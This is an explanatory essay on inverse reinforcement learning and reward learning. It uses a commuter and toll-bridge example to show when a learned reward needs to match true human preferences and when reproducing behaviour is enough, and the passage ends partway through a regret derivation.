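# When a learned reward must match true human preferences and when it need not

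## What a learned reward is and the two things people ask of it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a numerical score, the reward, from what people do or from the choices they make between options. This is useful because people can rarely write the reward down themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can see whether the egg came out right, but it is unclear what number a programmer should assign to each reading of the robot's sensors along the way. Once there is a reward, reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Economists have long worked on nearly the same inference problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, mostly to forecast how people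 will respond to a new tax or price. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that they independently arrived at similar mathematics.

### The commuter and the toll bridge

We can introduce the vocabulary with an invented example. Every morning, a commuter chooses between a river road and a toll bridge. The river road takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 19 minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 29 on the tenth, when traffic jams, so it averages 20. She always takes the river road, and an observer wants to know why.

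The fork is a situation (called a "state" in the technical literature), and the two roads are her possible actions. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another. Here they include the one-in-ten chance of a jam and the certainty of a toll booth on the bridge. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every situation, possibly at random, and hers is to take the river road. A reward function gives a number to each step she takes, so that a higher total means a better outcome for her.

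Let every minute of driving score −1. Two accounts of her behaviour then suggest themselves. Perhaps she dislikes tolls, so that paying one scores −15 and the river means nothing to her. Or perhaps she likes the river, so that the view scores +15 and the toll means nothing. The average totals for one morning are these:

| | Dislikes tolls | Likes the river |
|---|---|---|
| River road | −30 | −15 |
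| Bridge, with toll | −35 | −20 |
| Bridge, toll abolished | −20 | −20 |

While the toll is in place, the river road scores 5 points higher than the bridge under both accounts. Both therefore predict the same trips, and watching the commuter can't show which account is right. Their predictions differ only when the city abolishes the toll. If she dislikes tolls, she then switches to the bridge, but if she likes the river, she stays on the river road. Abolishing the toll changes the dynamics, because the bridge no longer leads past a toll booth, but it doesn't change what she values.

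Future mornings usually count for less than today's, which is standardly represented by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of today's reward, γ times tomorrow's, γ² times the next day's and so on. The true reward is the function that expresses what she values, and regret is the amount of it she loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose she dislikes tolls, but a navigation app has inferred that she likes the river. Until the tolls are abolished, she loses nothing by following the app's advice, so regret is zero. Afterwards the app still sends her along the river and she loses 10 points every morning, which at γ = 0.99 per day comes to 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. If she instead liked the river and the app had inferred that she dislikes tolls, she would lose 500 points.

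This problem also arises in transport research. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review work on route and activity choice in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They warn that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences, and that a reward that reproduces current trips may not give a credible forecast for a new toll or a closure. They also found little evidence from actual interventions.

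### From behaviour to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were the first to formalise inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas they defined IRL as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They had two uses in mind. A machine might learn a skill from a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour it observes, or a scientist might find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

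They also saw at once that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the commuter's. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a reward, but it is hard to see why a wide margin should be evidence of how the commuter feels about tolls or rivers.

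Any inference from actions to values needs an assumption about how values produce actions, and the commuter's trips alone cannot supply it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. If the observer assumed that the commuter always chooses the road that is worse for her, the same mornings on the river road would be evidence that she would be better off on the bridge.

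The simplest behavioural model is that the demonstrator acts optimally. People make mistakes, however, so most researchers allow for some noise. The usual way of doing so rests on the advantage of an action, written A(s, a). This is the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total from acting optimally throughout. The best action has an advantage of zero and every worse one has a negative advantage. A noisily optimal (or "Boltzmann-rational") demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it this way:

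π(a | s) = exp(β A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β A(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her in that situation, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. While the toll is in place, the bridge has an advantage of −5 under both accounts. She would then take the bridge on about 1 morning in 150 with β = 1, about 27 in 100 with β = 0.2, and half of mornings with β = 0.

A related model, maximum causal entropy, describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random. Skalse and Abate defend the bonus on the grounds that a person who sometimes makes mistakes does well to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin. Their example is a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes.

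Demonstrations are only one source of data. Some tasks are too hard for a person to perform, and there the researchers can show someone two behaviours and ask which is better. Write G(x) for the total reward along behaviour x. The standard model of a noisy comparison is

P(x preferred to y) = exp(β G(x)) / (exp(β G(x)) + exp(β G(y)))

Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. They fitted a neural network to people's judgements of video clips one to two seconds long, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They added this assumption because people err at some constant rate however obvious the choice, which the formula alone doesn't account for. The adjusted model predicts that people will choose even an overwhelmingly better clip only 95% of the time.

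Unlike demonstrations, comparisons let an observer ask the commuter about a trip she cannot yet take, over the bridge without its toll, and her answer would distinguish between the two accounts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that such questions can avoid uncertainty that demonstrations leave, though they require more mental work from the person answering.

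The two formulas are special cases of one model. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is exponentially more likely to pick a better option. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are everything the person could have done. Nobody writes down this second set, and Jeon and colleagues caution that the learner may get it wrong.

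### Copying a person and understanding one

The learned reward must meet very different standards in Ng and Russell's two uses. Skalse and Abate write that when IRL is a tool for imitation, it is not fundamentally important that the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with the imitation. But when the aim is to understand a person's preferences and motivations, they consider it crucial that the inferred preferences capture the real ones as faithfully as possible. Faithfulness is presumably also crucial for a machine meant to serve the person, at least once it has to act in situations where she has given no example.

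Whether a learned reward must match true preferences depends on its use, and the same reward can be adequate for imitation but useless for understanding. An app that predicts tomorrow's traffic on today's roads can use either account of the commuter, but a city council that wants to know how many drivers would switch to a free bridge needs the correct one.

Real cases of both kinds exist. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most roads stay the same from week to week, so this gain is weak evidence of whether the function captures drivers' reasons or a good stand-in for them. Rawat and Rust also discuss Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its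 past offers almost no variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences and computed how they would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. That conclusion would be unsupported if the estimated preferences merely reproduced past purchases.

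### Two ways to fit the data and still be wrong

A reward can reproduce every observation and yet differ from the true one, and this can happen for two quite separate reasons.

One is ambiguity, which means that several rewards fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. Let t be the points the commuter loses by paying the toll and v the points she gains from the view. While the toll stands, the river road leads by t + v − 10. If she is noisily optimal and the observer knows β, the observer can infer from how often she slips that t + v = 15, but every split of those 15 points between toll and view fits equally well. If she never slips, the observer can infer only that t + v is at least 10. Once the toll is abolished, the river road leads by v − 10, and the old trips don't determine v. Plenty of ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between rewards,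 such as a change of scale, never alter the best policy, while many others do, though perhaps only in situations that never came up in the demonstrations.

The other reason is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people actually decide. Suppose the commuter cares about neither tolls nor rivers and has never heard that the bridge opened. An algorithm that assumes she knows every road will still conclude that t + v is at least 10. This conclusion fits her behaviour perfectly but is false, and data from more mornings would only increase the algorithm's confidence in it. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe a similar case in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm assumes that the walker knew, it will infer that they like walking, when they actually wanted a drink. Some misspecification is probably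 unavoidable because, as Skalse and Abate observe, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

It matters whether the problem is ambiguity or misspecification, because fixing ambiguity can make misspecification worse. Suppose the city makes the bridge free for a week. If the commuter knows about the bridge, her choices that week show whether v exceeds 10, which resolves the ambiguity. If she hasn't heard of it, she keeps driving along the river, and the algorithm infers that she loves the view, now with what looks like experimental support.

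Researchers disagree about how closely a learned reward has to match the true one. Some hold that it only needs to reproduce behaviour. They cite Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), whose algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward but still performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, as measured by that reward. Others hold that the learned reward must capture what people value, because they want machines to act on human values in situations where there is no human behaviour to copy. A third group, including Skalse and colleagues, holds that ambiguity about the true reward is harmless as long as it doesn't change the outcome of the learned reward's intended use.

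## The view that reproducing behaviour is enough

This view rests mostly on the work of Abbeel and Ng, who began with highway driving. A driver weighs speed against safe distances, lane changes and much else. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each consideration should get. Engineers had also told them that people often adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want. They therefore aimed for a machine that does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, which is easier than finding the right weights.

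### A guarantee for any set of weights

The proof's one substantial assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner can measure. Let φ(s) be the list of k feature values in situation s, and w the list of weights. The reward is then R(s) = w · φ(s), where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. For the commuter at the toll bridge, the features could be minutes driven, tolls paid and river views. Her weights would then be (−1, −15, 0) if she dislikes tolls and (−1, 0, 15) if she likes the river.

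The weights are the same at every step, so in the value of a policy π they can move outside the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature. An observer can estimate them by counting, without knowing anything about anyone's preferences.

Now let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that those of an imitator π̃ lie within a distance ε of them. The difference between the two true values is

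|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second step works because Abbeel and Ng scale the reward so that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the length of w at or below 1. No step depends on which weights are the true ones, so the result holds for any weights scaled this way.

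Suppose an imitator of the commuter takes the river road on 99 mornings out of 100 and the bridge on the other. It averages 29.9 minutes, 0.01 tolls and 0.99 views a morning, while her commute takes 30 minutes, with no tolls and one view. The imitator gains an average of 0.1 points from the shorter time, but loses 0.15 points in tolls if she dislikes tolls, or in views if she likes the river. Either way, it averages 0.05 points a morning less than she does, and nobody has to find out why she avoids the bridge.

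Ambiguity and misspecification are therefore both harmless here. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and the inequality holds even for a demonstrator who acts badly. If the commuter has never heard of the bridge, an imitator that matches her still does as well as she does, judged by whatever she cares about. This is probably the best argument for the view, because nobody has a complete account of how people's values produce their actions and the guarantee holds without one.

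### Searching for a match

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by repeatedly guessing a reward:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

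Step 2 maximises the margin, as Ng and Russell's heuristic did, but here the weights only identify a way in which the imitators still differ from the demonstrator, and the margin doesn't have to be evidence of what anyone values. If every policy so far crosses the bridge too often, the new weights will penalise tolls or favour views, and the next policy will use the river road more. When the loop stops, no weights remain under which the demonstrator beats the whole collection by more than ε. The designer can then pick an acceptable policy by inspection, or have the machine draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within ε of the demonstrator's.

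Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). They also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. To come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. This number depends on how many features there are, but not on how many situations, so a large world need not require more demonstrations than a small one.

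They tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They gave the algorithm the blocks' locations but not their rewards. It came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations. A simple copier, which repeated the demonstrator's action on squares that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other copiers never reached the demonstrator's level because they learned a single rule of action for each block, which was too crude.

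With 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about 400,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence of coming within 5 points, out of a possible 100, of the demonstrator's performance. The bound is extremely cautious. But the test was favourable, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the algorithm received.

A second experiment had no known reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. The driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle and 13% on the left, compared with 60%, 23% and 9% for the learned policy. The weights behind that policy matched the driver's preferences less closely, giving the middle lane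 0.0078 and the left lane 0.0077, which makes the two lanes almost equally desirable. Abbeel and Ng thought that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but pointed out that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The learned policy also spent about 0.01% of the time in collisions, while the driver had none. This difference is tiny by the algorithm's measure, but it might matter more to a passenger.

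The guarantee weakens when the list of features leaves out something the commuter cares about. Suppose she takes the river road because it passes her mother's house, and a second river road is equally long and scenic but doesn't. An imitator that counts only minutes, tolls and views might take either. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the largest amount of reward per step that the features miss. If that amount is η, each policy's value can be off by up to η/(1 − γ), and the gap between two policies by up to twice as much. At γ = 0.99, missing a concern worth 0.01 per step can lower the value by up to 2 points out of 100. If the concern is worth 0.5 per step, the possible loss is all 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

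### Matching more than averages

Even with the right features, many policies can match. A motorist who always drives at 60 and one who tosses a coin each morning between 40 and 80 have the same average speed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng gave no way of choosing among such policies. They proposed the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features but is otherwise as random as possible, on the grounds that any other choice would favour some paths without evidence. Gleave and Toyer give a further justification, which is that this distribution minimises the expected prediction loss if an adversary can choose the truth from everything consistent with the data. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form:

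P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is a list of reward weights, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm learns θ by comparing the model's predicted feature totals with those of real drivers. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways, and it continues adjusting weights until all the totals match. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, whatever the drivers' actual weights are.

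In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the weights are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce a constraint in an optimisation problem. Here the constraint is that the model's average features must match the demonstrator's. A weight of −15 on tolls is then the penalty that makes the model pay tolls as rarely as the commuter does. It may also measure how much she dislikes paying them, but the method works just as well if it doesn't.

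Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the dependence on a list of features by matching a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The coin-tossing motorist and the steady one have different occupancy measures, so they no longer count as a match. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward that depends only on situations and actions, including rewards that no short list of features could express.

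Ho and Ermon then proved that if an algorithm runs maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward and trains a policy on the inferred reward, that policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so the trained policy is the demonstrator's own. The inferred reward again serves as a set of multipliers. Since the aim is often just to imitate, Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should do the extra work of learning a reward first.

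An exact match is impractical, however, because a limited set of demonstrations leaves out most combinations of situation and action, and an exact match would forbid all of them. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, approximates the match with two neural networks. One, the discriminator, estimates whether the imitator or the demonstrator produced a given action in a given situation. The other, the imitator, learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The two train in alternation, and the discriminator's output serves as a temporary reward for the imitator.

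If the imitation succeeds completely, the best possible discriminator gives every action even odds of having come from the demonstrator. The final reward is then the same for every action, so it contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) doesn't count GAIL as a full IRL method because it doesn't recover the reward function.

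GAIL still imitates very well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run, with demonstrators they had trained on known rewards. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and it equalled the demonstrator on the humanoid, where copying actions never got past 60%. Two algorithms that relied on weighted sums of features did worse than random behaviour on a four-legged robot, which suggests that a poor list of features is a problem in practice as well as in theory. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as many trials in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) builds on GAIL's formulation for settings in which several agents act at once.

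### Why not just copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning, the direct alternative, treats imitation as ordinary prediction of what the demonstrator did in a given situation. It needs no reward and no simulator. On one of Ho and Ermon's tasks, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

When a learner only copies behaviour, its errors compound. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up in a position the demonstrator was never in, where the learner has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) cites a result that a model with error rate ε on its test data can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the accumulated error. A reward helps because it also scores situations missing from the demonstrations.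 If the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, steering back still scores better than drifting further. The learner can discover this by practising in a simulator, even if the demonstrator never drifted.

Another reason is that a reward can be more compact than a policy. Barnes and colleagues (2023), who built the Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust discuss, explain why in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. The best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a table of actions would need a separate version for each destination, while a single table of rewards works for all of them. On a map of 200 million road segments, the table of actions would be 200 million times larger. The service can also compute the reward of each segment once, store it, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. For all of this, the reward only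 has to favour routes that resemble the ones drivers take, even if it isn't what they value.

### Predicting routes

Maximum entropy IRL was first used to model route choice. Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Maximum entropy IRL matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance on 53% of the test trips, compared with 43% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

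They also tried a model in which drivers make noisy decisions at every junction, much like the noisily optimal commuter. The two models differ when, for example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. The junction model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third. The junction model scored 51%. Comparing scores is a good way to choose between behavioural models if the aim is prediction, but a difference of two percentage points is little evidence of how taxi drivers think.

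The Google Maps study applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Barnes and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. Their baseline, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, was correct for 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in nine cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

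The comparisons in the nine cities also show where the improvement came from. For cars, the baseline was right 42.7% of the time. A reward based on general features of roads, such as distance and surface, reached 45.5%. A reward with a separate adjustable number for every road segment reached 49.3%, and adding a neural network brought it to 50.3%. About half of the gain came from the numbers attached to particular road segments, which help predict trips on existing roads but couldn't predict how drivers would respond to a new one.

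Some of these numbers clearly have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The algorithm corrected the error by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This makes the model's predictions correct, but it doesn't mean that drivers there like passing gates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

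Another reason for caution is that the trips come from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many of them were presumably following its suggestions, so some of the behaviour the model predicts may reflect what earlier versions of Google Maps recommended.

More recent work still tests models by how well they reproduce routes. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, start from the finding that only about 40 to 60% of travellers take the objectively fastest route. They assume that everyone takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, and train a neural network to find perceived costs that would lead to each observed route. The network reproduced routes better than the models they compared it with. Since many sets of costs produce the same route, they added a penalty that keeps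 the costs close to average travel times. They hope that the costs will also explain why drivers in identical traffic choose differently. The matched routes support the network's predictions, but the explanation depends partly on the penalty they chose.

In their review, Tran and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a policy is enough for prediction, and that trips held back from training are a fair test of it for the same population and road network. They warn that a flexible reward can absorb measurement errors, congestion and the absence of alternatives, as happened at the gate in Nottingham.

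### Predicting other drivers

Engineers can use models of human drivers to test self-driving cars in simulation before risking them on the road. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained GAIL on recordings of highway traffic for this purpose. For these tests, it matters that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. A model that recovered drivers' motives but produced unrealistic traffic would be useless.

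*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes its learned reward as a "surrogate", a signal for training a policy that mimics human drivers. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses maximum entropy IRL to estimate each driver's social value orientation, which is how the driver weighs other people's outcomes against their own, as part of a system that predicts where vehicles will go. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) also covers work that learns a separate reward for each type of traffic scenario. This is reasonable for prediction, even though a driver's values probably don't change from one scenario to the next.

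Predicting a person's behaviour is harder when a robot plans its actions around that person, because the person will react to what the robot does. Swamy and colleagues simulated a robot car in the middle lane behind two slow trucks, with a human driver behind it. The best move was to merge into the left lane in front of the human, who would then make room. They compared robots that inferred a reward for the human with robots that used a neural network to predict the human's actions directly.

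When the simulated human maximised a reward of the assumed form, the reward-based robot performed best from the start. The robot that used a network trained on the same demonstrations never learned to merge. Those demonstrations contained only weak reactions to the robot, so it planned to let the human pass. Collecting more data while driving didn't help, because a robot that never merges gets no data on how people respond to merging. The network-based robot caught up only after the network was given data from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as many examples.

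Swamy and colleagues then violated the assumptions by simulating drivers with blind spots, drivers who planned only one step ahead, drivers who panicked, and aggressive drivers who wanted to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based robot still did at least as well as the alternative. With the aggressive driver, it succeeded because it wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so it merged. Its planner looked only a short way ahead, so with a correct prediction it would not have merged, even though merging paid off in the long run.

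This partly supports the view, since a false account of a person can lead to good decisions, but it also shows that such an account can be useful by luck. In an earlier version of Swamy and colleagues' task, the robot approached from behind to get the human to move over, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. All of their humans were simulated, so we can't tell from the experiments how often wrong predictions would work as well with real drivers. Swamy and colleagues expect that direct prediction would usually do better with enough data of the right kind.

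### Narrow value learning and its limits

In AI alignment, "narrow value learning" means methods that aim to produce the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting that behaviour to extend to unfamiliar situations. Ambitious value learning tries to work out the standards by which people judge outcomes, so that a machine can apply them to situations nobody has faced and do better than any person could. A narrow method succeeds if it produces the right behaviour, whether it uses a reward or only imitates people. Its domain can be as narrow as predicting what someone likes to eat or as broad as helping them achieve their goals in life, which comes close to the ambitious aim.

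Most research on IRL is narrow in this sense, and its supporters accept two limits. The first is that the machine must stay in roughly the same domain. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics, so a match on today's roads may no longer hold when conditions change. If the city abolishes the toll, the commuter may switch to the bridge, while an imitator that keeps to the river road does only as well as she used to. A change of region can also matter. When Barnes and colleagues tested rewards learned in one region on the roads of another, accuracy fell.

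The other limit is the demonstrator's performance. Abbeel and Ng's inequality implies that an imitator whose features are within ε of the demonstrator's can perform at most ε better or worse. Syed and Schapire later treated the problem as a game in which the learner can sometimes outperform the demonstrator by more than ε. Learning from human comparisons is another way to exceed this limit, though it can still be narrow.

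Matching a demonstrator's behaviour can even make a machine perform worse than it could. Suppose a farmer picks 50 strawberries and 50 raspberries an hour and values them equally. A robot that can't pick raspberries could pick 100 strawberries in the same time. If its task is to match the farmer's count of each berry as closely as possible, it will stop at 50 strawberries, because each additional one takes it further from the farmer's count. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can do whatever the demonstrator does.

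For a route planner or a traffic simulator, these are small sacrifices. There is also a more principled reason to accept them: in situations unlike any they have met, people may not yet have formed standards for judging the outcome. In that case there is no true reward for the machine to recover, and matching what people do in familiar situations may be the most anyone can ask of it.

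## The view that the reward must capture what people value

Ambitious value learning aims to outperform every demonstrator, so its reward must accurately capture both what people do and what they value. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, argued in an essay that learning what people value is a separate problem from predicting what they do, and that better prediction won't solve it.

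### Why perfect prediction only gives mimicry

Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the commuter would do after any sequence of observations. The table covers mornings when the bridge is free and when the river floods, and it includes her answer to any possible question. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation, in any reasonable form, to what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real learners have far less to work with, and considers it wide open.

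The table predicts her perfectly, so a machine that relies on the most accurate model of her will do what she would do, including making her mistakes. To do better, it has to depart from the table where she makes mistakes and follow it everywhere else, which requires a model of her mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Predicting her accurately isn't enough to find it, because two models can reproduce every entry in the table and still disagree about which entries are mistakes.

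Suppose she takes the bridge on 27 mornings out of 100 while the toll is in place, as the noisily optimal model predicts when β = 0.2. In that model, each trip over the bridge is a mistake that leaves her 5 points worse off, so a machine acting for her should always choose the river road. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose optimally but respond to things the observer can't see. Perhaps she felt impatient on those 27 mornings and the bridge was the better road for her. A machine that always chose the river road would then make her worse off. Both accounts predict the same trips, but they imply opposite choices for the machine on those 27 mornings.

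Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes is good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally. It probably isn't good enough for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Human decisions come from messy processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and Christiano suspects that any principled account of what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue. Describing how people fall short of their goals may be as hard as modelling their behaviour completely, and a modeller can't check a list of mistakes against the data, which is the usual test of a model.

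### The smoker who would never quit

Steinhardt and Evans describe a person whose behaviour doesn't reveal his values under any conditions. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the damage to his health, or he may believe that he would start again whatever he did. An assistant that served Bob well would presumably not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans don't regard this as paternalism, because the assistant would be acting on Bob's values, not someone else's.

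A week without tolls would show how much the commuter likes the river, but no such experiment would help with Bob. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of imagined situations, so a standard IRL algorithm would accept it even after an endless series of random experiments. People who doubt the theory do so because they know something about addiction and what people tend to care about. Steinhardt and Evans think this kind of insight is hard to turn into formal assumptions.

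They conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values. Bob's case shows why it isn't sufficient. They give no separate example of why it isn't necessary, but one would be Bob's sister, who may know that he cares about living to see his grandchildren without being able to predict how many cigarettes he will smoke today.

Selecting models by their accuracy can even favour the wrong values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which they simply enjoy boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans are not sure that the true explanation would eventually predict better by capturing finer details. They cite language modelling, where simple models that ignored the tree structure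 of grammar predicted the next word better than models that included it.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the difficulty into mathematical form. They treat a person's policy π as the product of two things, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias:

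π = p(R)

The planner p, which maps a reward R to a policy, serves as the behavioural model, except that the observer now has to infer it along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the observer knows the person's policy π and the dynamics completely, so further observation can't help. A pair (p, R) fits the person if applying p to R gives π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

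That planner is absurd, but the trouble doesn't depend on it. The following pairs all reproduce everything the commuter does:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her exactly |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she would do |
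| Indifferent, returning her policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
| Her real planner, reversed | Her real reward, negated | Make things as bad for her as it can |

In the first pair, Armstrong and Mindermann use a "greedy" planner that looks only at the next step. The made-up reward gives its maximum at every step for doing what she does anyway, so the greedy choice is also the best one in the long run. A machine that adopted this reward would imitate her perfectly, like the mimic in Christiano's argument. The last pair combines a negated reward with a reversed planner, which treats any reward as the real planner would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. This pair is the most dangerous because the machine receives only the negated reward and, not being anti-rational, would try to maximise it.

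An observer who can't exclude any reward can't avoid the risk of a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for a machine that sees a corrupted reward. A short calculation shows why it holds. Let V be the value of the machine's policy under R, and let best(R) and worst(R) be the highest and lowest values that any policy can reach. Under −R, the machine's policy has value −V, and the best possible value is −worst(R). The regrets under the two rewards add up to

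(best(R) − V) + (−worst(R) + V) = best(R) − worst(R)

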